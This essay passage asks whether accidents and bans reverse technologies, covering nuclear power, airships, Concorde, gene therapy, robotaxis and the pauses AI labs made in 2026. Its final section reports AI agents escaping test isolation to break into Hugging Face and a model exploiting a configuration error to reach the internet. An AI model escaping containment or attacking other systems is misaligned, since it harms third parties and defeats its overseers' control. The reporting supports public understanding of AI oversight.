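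Lock-in could also keep her from switching. Over time she might build narrow aisles and staircases that suit people, and the town might open a school for packers. Robots would then have to be enough better than people to cover the cost of rebuilding everything around them. The history of Roman towns suggests that such lock-in can last for centuries.

Michaels and Rauch (2017), in *Resetting the urban network*, compared what happened to towns in Britain and France after the Western Roman Empire collapsed. Town life ended for a time in Britain but continued in France. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, French towns were more often on Roman sites than British ones, and the difference has lasted. According to a discussion of the paper quoted in the blog post *stickiness of cities* (2017), 16 of France's 20 largest cities are on or near the site of a Roman town, compared with 2 of Britain's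 20.

Medieval Britons could build their towns where ships could reach them, while many French towns stayed inland. By 1700, according to the same discussion, 87 percent of Britain's urban population lived in towns with access to the sea, compared with 56 percent of France's. Michaels and Rauch found that towns without coastal access grew more slowly between 1200 and 1800 in both countries, and concluded that many French towns missed out on growth by staying where they were.

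Davis and Weinstein think people returned to the bombed Japanese cities mainly because of lasting advantages such as harbours, rivers and flat land. But the French stayed in places with poor access to trade, presumably because the roads, markets and neighbours were already there and nobody gained by moving alone. Much of what made up the old Japanese cities, including these things, also survived the bombing. So people may return to an old pattern because it is better, or because enough of it survived to draw them back.

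How long a shock must last to reverse displacement depends on why firms automate. If they automate only because everything around them is built for machines, a long enough interruption could end the practice, just as one led people in Britain to abandon most of the Roman town sites. If they automate because machines are cheaper or stronger, they will probably return to it even after a very long interruption, just as people in Britain eventually built towns again. The Roman collapse delayed town life there for centuries and then redirected it to better places.

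The comparison involves only two countries, which differed in more than whether their towns survived. It is still a reason not to judge a shock by its size alone. How long the interruption lasted and how much people could resume afterwards had more effect on where they lived.

### Common errors of judgement

People often blame an event for a decline that had already begun. Orders for American nuclear reactors, for instance, had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident. Comparing what followed an event with the trend before it helps to avoid this mistake. For example, Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but had been falling more slowly since the mid-2010s. Anyone whose chart started in 2019 might blame the covid-19 pandemic for the slower fall, although the slowdown began several years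 before the pandemic.

Davis and Weinstein guarded against a related mistake by accounting for growth before the war. Their first estimate suggested that the cities had recovered completely by 1960, but part of that apparent recovery was growth that had begun before the bombing.

Governments and companies can announce a halt without carrying it out, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Sales of robots and chips are better evidence than announcements, but they take time to respond. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so capacity could keep growing for that long after a genuine decision to stop, while builders finish sites already started. New orders and construction starts would show a change sooner.

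Finally, studying only the technologies that people abandoned can exaggerate the effect of accidents. Suppose 8 out of 10 abandoned technologies had a serious accident shortly before the end. If 80 out of 100 technologies still in use had an equally serious accident at some point, the accidents may have made no difference. Similarly, Britain lost its network of towns after the Roman Empire collapsed there, but France went through the same collapse and kept much of its network. Someone who studied only Britain could wrongly conclude that the fall of an empire wipes out its towns.

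## Accidents and bans that turned earlier technologies back

Shipping, mining and aviation have all continued after accidents that killed hundreds of people. Nuclear power, passenger airships and Concorde are the best-known technologies that people say an accident stopped. A fair comparison of them must cover what happened, whether the technology was already in decline, what people could use instead, who had the power to forbid it, and how long the change lasted.

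### American reactor orders and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. The control panel didn't show that the valve was open, and about half of the reactor's core melted before engineers closed the valve. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that people within 16 kilometres received about 0.08 millisieverts of radiation, compared with roughly 2 in a normal year. It also reports that studies had found no health effects.

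American utilities stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They started no new ones for about thirty years after it, and many people blame the accident. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979.

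Koomey and Hultman think slower growth in demand was one of the main reasons. Electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, doubling every ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it every 23 years. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then rose to around 20 percent, which hurt companies that had to borrow for years before a plant earned anything.

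Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident itself halted the growth of the American reactor fleet by turning the public against nuclear power. Csereklyei's estimates for the United States also show a steep drop in construction from 1979. But her calculation for single countries leaves out interest rates and spare capacity, so it can't separate the effect of the accident from other changes at about that time. The safety rules that followed raised costs and delayed some reactors already under construction. The accident probably worsened an existing slump and made a recovery less likely.

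Three Mile Island's other reactor, which the accident didn't damage, restarted in 1985. It supplied more than 800,000 homes and closed in 2019, when cheap gas and slow growth in demand were hurting reactors across the country, according to Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close*. In 2024 its owner announced plans to restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft.

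### How much Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and resettled another 200,000 in later years.

Csereklyei estimated how Three Mile Island and Chernobyl affected reactor construction, using the capacity that 31 countries began building each year between 1965 and 2009. She controlled for each country's energy use and the capacity it had started building the year before. She detected no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl she estimated a coefficient of −0.82. Because she measured construction in logarithms, this implies that the accident reduced construction by about 56 percent (1 − e^(−0.82)). She instead interpreted it as meaning that construction would have been 82 percent higher without the accident.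 When she allowed for a steady downward trend over the whole period, the coefficient shrank to −0.54, which implies a reduction of about 42 percent.

Both figures are rough. In at least half of Csereklyei's observations, the country started no reactor that year. She therefore added one megawatt to every observation so that she could take logarithms, and the size of the coefficient depends on that choice. To decide how many years each accident had affected each country, she tried 30,504 combinations and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to exaggerate the effect. By her estimates, Chernobyl's influence ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005, but lasted until at least 2009 in Germany, Belgium and Canada.

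In a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted the reactors operating in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, and the average democracy added 0.7 to 1.2 fewer. Some of this drop must be due to the slump of the 1970s, because utilities had ordered the reactors that opened in the late 1980s long before the accident. But Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the decline in democracies to construction delays, which could have started right after the accident.

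Makarin and colleagues also found that after Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who had received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, a pattern that was absent before the accident. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Coal and oil interests had lobbied against it for decades, and the accident seems to have made their lobbying more effective.

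The Soviet Union had less scope for this. The CIA's *The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) predicted that the country would lose only three or four of 35 new reactors because of the disaster, and that trouble manufacturing components would hold the programme back more.

### Why Germany left and China built

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After Fukushima, with state elections close, Merkel reversed course. Operators disconnected about 8 gigawatts of capacity, and parliament required the remaining reactors to close by 2022.

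The reactors had supplied about 18 percent of Germany's electricity, so closing them was expensive. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the first closures cost society three to eight billion euros a year, because power companies burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. But Germany could afford the alternatives, which were coal and gas plants, a growing number of wind turbines and solar panels, and electricity bought from its neighbours. It switched off its last three reactors in 2023, a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas.

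Friedrich Merz, the present German chancellor, regrets his country's decision to give up nuclear power. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) quotes him calling the decision "irreversible", because the operators told him they had gone too far with demolition. Here lock-in keeps a technology out of use, since the ban might not have survived a change of government if the plants had been ready to restart.

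China's government suspended approvals of new reactors after Fukushima and resumed them in late 2012. Demand for electricity was rising fast, state-owned companies built the plants, and opponents could not vote the government out. Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about 2 billion dollars each. In the US state of Georgia, the estimated cost of two reactors had risen from 14 billion dollars to 23 billion.

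A German law could not stop China from building reactors. Over the past 20 years, China has gained around 50 reactors and the rest of the world has lost around 50, according to *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*, an article in The Ecologist that is critical of the industry. The worldwide total has therefore stayed roughly the same.

### The renewed demand of 2025 and 2026

Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. Belgium repealed its phase-out law that year. Japan, which shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, has restarted 15, and another ten are in the approval process. Isachenkov reports that war in the Middle East has made governments more anxious about imported fuel, and that a US official cited artificial intelligence's electricity needs as another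 reason to build reactors.

So far, countries have talked about building reactors much more than they have built them. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts ten construction starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. The *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, counts a second start in Russia. World capacity stayed at 420 gigawatts because retirements offset new capacity. Two-thirds of the retired capacity was in Belgium, which repealed its nuclear phase-out law that same year. To meet its goal of tripling capacity by 2050, the industry would eventually have to build about six times as fast as it does now.

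In Japan, the Fukushima accident caused a long delay for the reactors that have restarted. Much of Europe has built few reactors in the generation since Chernobyl, and nuclear power's share of Europe's electricity has fallen from about a third in 1990 to about 15 percent. Europe's slowdown could also be called a delay only if speeches supporting nuclear power are followed by new orders.

### Airships, gene therapy and Concorde

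The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, and 36 people died. It was full of flammable hydrogen because the United States, which controlled nearly all the world's helium, restricted exports. No airline has offered regular long-distance airship travel since.

By 1937, however, Germany was the only country still running such a service. Britain had given up its large airships after one crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, and the US Navy had lost two in 1933 and 1935. Aeroplanes were improving quickly, and in 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in about a day, compared with two or three days on the *Hindenburg*. The fire probably ended passenger airships a few years earlier than competition would have. The decision also depended on only a few organisations, since one German company operated the ships, the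 US government refused it helium in 1938, and the German government scrapped the last two ships in 1940.

The supersonic airliner Concorde had an even smaller fleet. Airlines flew only 14, partly because the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris and killed 113 people. Engineers strengthened the tyres and lined the fuel tanks, and flights resumed in November 2001. Two years later, both airlines that owned Concordes had retired them, citing low demand and maintenance costs. Passengers switched to ordinary jets, which took about twice as long to cross the Atlantic. The accident stopped flights for about fifteen months, but Concorde was retired mainly for economic reasons.

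Gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, lost investors and scientists after a patient's death in 1999. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died that September, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a corrective gene. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the university's gene therapy trials. The field was already struggling, and an expert panel had warned in 1995 that researchers were overselling weak results. In 2002 doctors in a French trial found that the treatment had given a child leukaemia.

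But many patients with inherited diseases had no other treatment, so researchers still had a reason to continue, and many switched to milder viruses. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and the FDA approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. Gelsinger's death delayed the technology and redirected it towards safer methods. It is hard to say how long the delay was, because the early methods worked badly and would have needed years of research anyway.

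### Japan's guns

In all these cases people replaced one machine with another, or with a safer version. The best-known claim that a society went back from a machine to human skill is that Japan gave up guns under the Tokugawa. A farmer could learn to shoot in weeks and then kill a swordsman who had trained since childhood, so giving up guns would have restored the value of the swordsman's training.

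In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies used them by the thousand. Perrin thought the Japanese gave them up partly because the samurai, the warrior class, despised a weapon that let commoners kill them. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin also thought it proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life. The historian Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, liked the book but could not see how the episode proved that.

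According to the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the government controlled the supply of guns after gathering the gunsmiths in one place. From 1607 they needed official approval for every order, and the government approved almost none but its own. For most of the eighteenth century it alternated between ordering 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next, an average of about 140 a year. At that rate, equipping the 10,000 gunners who reportedly fought at the battle of Nagashino in 1575 would have taken about 70 years.

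Japanese historians reject the idea that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their archival evidence. In the main parts of one domain (a feudal lord's territory), villagers owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In another domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000, while the warriors had only 200. Villagers also took guns to protests, but fired them as signals because they and the lords had an informal understanding not to shoot each other.

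Historians disagree about why Japanese armies stopped using guns. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, whom lupusyonderboy quotes, say that guns lost their purpose when the civil wars ended. Alexander Astroth replies that the government deliberately stopped manufacturing and innovation. These explanations are compatible, since peace removed most of the demand and the controls made it hard for a lord to rearm. But according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai evaded the controls by sending craftsmen to learn gunmaking in secret and setting up a hidden works that ran until the nineteenth century.

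Japan stopped developing guns and using them in war, but people still used them on farms. Swordsmen did not take back the gunners' work, because there was hardly any fighting, and many samurai became officials. The halt ended when foreign navies gave the government a reason to want modern weapons. By the mid-nineteenth century, it was already urging the lords it had once disarmed to make guns, and Perry's arrival in 1853 made the need more pressing. After 1868, a new government fitted thousands of the old guns with modern firing mechanisms and used them to put down samurai rebels.

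### The conditions for a lasting change

The table compares the cases. It leaves out Ukraine and Taiwan, which serve as tests below.

| Case | Already in decline? | Substitute | Who could stop it | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 1979 | Yes, orders had collapsed | Coal and gas | Regulators and utilities | About 30 years without a new start |
| German reactors, 2011 | Politically | Coal, gas, wind, solar, imports | Parliament | 15 years so far |
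| Airships, 1937 | Yes | Aeroplanes and ships | One company and two governments | Nearly 90 years so far |
| Gene therapy, 1999 | Struggling, still experimental | None for many patients | Drug regulators in each country | 13 years until Europe's first approval |
| Concorde, 2000 | Yes | Slower jets | Two airlines | 23 years so far |
| Japanese guns, from 1607 | War had ended | Swords | One government | More than 200 years |

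The number of deaths does little to explain why some accidents turned a technology back. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, and one patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died in the gene therapy trial, yet both events set back their fields. Reversals lasted where people had a tolerable substitute and where a few owners or a single government could end the technology's use. In most cases, the technology had also lost customers or political support before the event. Germany, however, closed reactors that were still useful to their owners, which shows that a determined government can end a technology that works if it can pay for the substitute.

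Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident of all, led Ukraine to ban new nuclear plants, but the ban lasted only three years. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Kyiv in 1989, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes, and in 1990 parliament declared a five-year moratorium. After parliament cancelled it in 1993, Ukraine brought three more reactors into operation. The Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington, reports that nuclear plants came to supply more than half of the country's electricity. Ukraine's economy was collapsing and it depended on Russia for oil and gas, so it could not afford a substitute. Italy also had little fuel of its own, but it was rich enough to import gas and electricity. It closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987 and has not replaced them.

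Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025 without having had a major nuclear accident, even though it imports nearly all its fuel. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, the newsletter writer jlovering traces the closure to the years after military rule, when opposition to nuclear power became part of opposition to the old regime. The movement began long before the Fukushima accident, which strengthened it. An accident is therefore not always necessary for a country to give up a technology, and where a movement against the technology already exists, an accident may only determine when the country does so.

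### Judging a new accident

The first thing to check after a serious accident with robots or AI is whether orders were already falling. If they were rising, as they are for AI chips, airships and Concorde are poor guides, because both were losing customers or the support of rivals before their accidents. Gene therapy, which researchers returned to with safer methods, is a better comparison.

An accident would return work to people only if they were the best remaining substitute for the machine. When Germany closed its reactors, nobody went back to generating electricity by hand. Similarly, if a robot in the imaginary warehouse kills a packer, the owner can buy a slower model from another manufacturer, and displacement continues. Even if people got the work back, they would keep it only if the ban also bound the warehouse's competitors. Germany's experience suggests that what happens to the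 old equipment matters too. A firm that has only switched its robots off can restart them if a new government lifts the ban, while one that has scrapped them would have to pay for automation again.

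## AI accidents and the pauses that followed

Robotaxis take over a driver's whole job at once. If a crash takes them off the road, human drivers can do the work again the same evening without training. Robotaxi accidents are therefore a favourable test of the idea that an incident could return work to people.

### Robotaxis after two accidents

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software failed to predict that she would cross its path. The Uber employee whose job was to take over in an emergency was looking at her phone. Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state. Uber resumed tests on a smaller scale in Pittsburgh nine months later, and in December 2020 it agreed to hand the loss-making unit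 to the start-up Aurora. Uber's app now offers rides in robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and merged what remained of Cruise into its work on driver assistance. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

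Much of that competition came from Waymo, which kept its permits. Waymo provided about 10,000 paid rides a week in August 2023, two months before the Cruise accident, and more than 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every four months. By February 2026, it reported about 400,000 rides a week.

Cruise never recovered, but its accident barely slowed the displacement of drivers. The state had acted only against Cruise's conduct, so San Francisco passengers could still call a Waymo as well as a human driver. Regulators also had a reason not to go further, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States. Waymo reports in its own studies that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. If the studies are right, a ban on robotaxis would return work to drivers but cause more injuries.

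### How often anyone stops a harmful system

California could stop Cruise because driverless cars need a state permit. Most AI systems don't need one, and Perez (2026) found in *The Law of Stop* that people seldom stop them after they do harm. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, started with about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different companies classified each incident independently, under rules he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents, and in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system.

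The 80 percent is a share of recorded harms, not of all AI failures. If an engineer notices a fault and switches the system off before it hurts anyone, the case is unlikely to appear in such a collection. Some harms are also over before anyone could intervene, such as when a fake video has already spread. Using two language models makes the result less likely to reflect one model's quirks, but both could make the same mistake when a news report is vague. The sample also covers every kind of AI harm, including many unrelated to replacing workers.

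Perez found that when a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to stop the system in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. An agent's work can run in several places at once, so switching it off in one place may leave it running in another. Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI systems, and none fully explained when a system may restart.

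Governments can still improvise. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, but trained a filter to block it and restored access in stages by 1 July. The government showed that it could take a leading AI product off the market within days, but the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks.

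### Whether a warning shot would restrain a race

Some people who worry about AI put their hopes in a warning shot, an AI accident that does limited harm but shows that a far worse one is possible. Such an accident might frighten companies and governments into holding back before anything worse happens.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a catastrophe would not reverse the displacement of humans by machines. Tan, a finance researcher, models a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the winner's system goes disastrously wrong, both players suffer equally. Because the harm to each player is the same whoever causes the disaster, it doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so.

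This example is much simpler than Tan's model, which also covers how the value of AGI changes over time. Suppose companies A and B are competing for a prize worth 100. The first to deploy wins it, unless the system causes a disaster, which has a probability of 0.2 and costs each company 1,000. If A deploys first, it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If A waits and B deploys, A has no chance of the prize but still bears the risk, so it can expect −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. If both hold back, each gets 0.

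| Cost of a disaster to each company | A deploys first | A waits and B deploys | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | −60 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −120 | −200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −1,920 | −2,000 | 0 |

If A is sure that B will deploy, going first leaves A 80 better off in every row. Making the disaster ten times as harmful worsens both choices by the same amount. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players rationally deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the disaster becomes more harmful.

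The last column leads to a more hopeful conclusion. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. In the example, the threshold is a cost of 400, where the expected loss equals the expected prize of 80. Above that, a company that trusts its rival to hold back would lose by deploying, so neither has a reason to deploy first.

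Abraham, Kavner and Moon study players who are deciding whether to start racing, so each can respond to the other's restraint, while Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. A warning shot could make a difference in the first situation. Suppose the cost of a disaster is 300, and an accident raises both companies' estimate of its probability from 0.2 to 0.4. The value of deploying against a rival who holds back then falls from 20 to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. Restraint is now the better choice for each company if it believes the other will also hold back. Otherwise, deploying first is still better by 60.

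The effect of a warning shot therefore depends on whether it gives rivals a way to check on each other, as well as on how much it frightens them. Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything also matters, because going first is worth less if the runner-up still receives much of the prize. Leading AI companies have so far released similar models within months of one another, and several of them earn large revenues. Tan suggests sharing the prize as a remedy, along with making developers legally liable for the harm they cause.

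Tan's argument also applies only to losses that everyone shares. The Cruise accident was expensive for GM but not for Waymo, so GM had a reason to leave that Tan's players don't have. Most accidents so far have been like this, so they can change how one company behaves even if Tan is right about a catastrophe.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's two pauses

The events of 2026 are a first test of these ideas. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They reached the internet, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion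 to its own agents, and it disclosed this on 21 July.

This fits the definition of a warning shot well, because the damage was limited but agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company without anyone telling them to. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September that their models had also broken into other organisations during security tests.

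On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most capable models and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause covered only two weeks of one type of training, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart of its largest planned training run to 28 August. On 3 September the company began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

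Customers were not put off. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its 200-dollar ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power. At a staff meeting that week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that they might find it hard to agree. Altman was looking for an assurance that rivals would hold back too, which the simplified example suggests a company needs.

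Later in September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that this was the second pause in three months and that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, so the pause could have lasted at most eleven days.

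OpenAI also changed how it runs its research. The Insider describes a system called Control Room, which requires every research task to get permission before a model produces any output. If a person or a monitoring program withdraws permission, the task stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until the system works again. Perez found that the technical means to stop agents were missing, and Control Room supplies part of them. It also lets OpenAI continue training with more confidence, so the research is redirected rather than halted, much as gene therapists returned to their research with milder viruses.

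OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt may have cost more than either training pause, because it withheld a finished product from customers. But GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so employers could keep using it to automate work.

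The next day President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. The auditors are its most useful part, because a voluntary accord can help companies that want to hold back if it lets them see what the others are doing. But it does little to protect them from a company that signs and keeps racing.

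### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's reply

The longest pause was at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

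In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI offers great benefits and because he believes people can build it safely. He wanted companies to slow down enough to manage the risks. He also asked for a federal law that would include risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on AI systems that build their successors, and rules on the pace of frontier development.

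Amodei favors a rule that blocks a model above a certain level of ability until its developer has adequate safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, with exceptions for safety work.

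OpenAI replied within hours. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports two proposed principles. The first is that the limits should rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, since even a well-behaved system could slip out of human control. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of ability.

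OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, so a regulator could in principle use perplexity to track capability. But UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes it hard to compare companies. OpenAI also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and said that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

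The two companies disagree mainly about enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to give an agency the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI calls for common standards without explaining what governments would do to a company that ignored them. Neither proposal would return work to people, because both allow AI to become more capable once developers have met the safety conditions, and neither restricts how employers use existing models.

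### How much six weeks delays

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task its models could reliably complete, measured by how long the task would take a person, was doubling about every four months, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. At that rate, a six-week delay amounts to about a third of a doubling (42 of about 122 days). If a model could have handled 24-hour tasks by a certain date without the delay, it would instead handle tasks of about 19 hours (24 / 2^(42/122) ≈ 19).

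Amodei considers this a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This view has some support from the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before.

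But a third of a doubling is probably an overestimate. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time. Researchers can use what they learn in November and December to improve the run that starts in January. The later run may also have more computing power, because the supply of chips is growing.

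Anthropic also kept releasing models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Pretraining happens long before a product reaches customers, so firms automating work in November would have noticed nothing.

Tech Trenches raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. False statements in such a document carry legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes some delay did take place. Anthropic also warned investors in the document that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors.

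Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious blow. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise isn't good evidence that investors liked the delay, because a large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, according to Tech Trenches.

The delay could also last longer than six weeks, or matter more than its length suggests. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. The company has moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. If they stay there, development could remain slower after pretraining starts.

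Even so, Anthropic's offer of voluntary 14-day waiting periods disappointed people who want a much longer slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to become dangerously capable once it began improving itself. One waiting period per generation would then add only 12 weeks in total.

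Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States has a far shorter lead than that over China, so he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. His plan is compatible with Tan's point about a rival that won't stop, but he wants negotiators to test China's intentions first.

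### Whether the incidents changed policy

The evidence that these incidents changed the direction of policy is stronger than the length of the pauses suggests. According to Tech Trenches, as of June 2026 Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for the international capacity to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, and according to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day. By November, Anthropic was delaying its training without waiting for its rivals.

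The newsletter writer thezvi observed in August, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that many people who follow AI closely had grown far more alarmed as details of the breach came out. The United States and China also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement, which could become a small part of the checking that mutual restraint requires.

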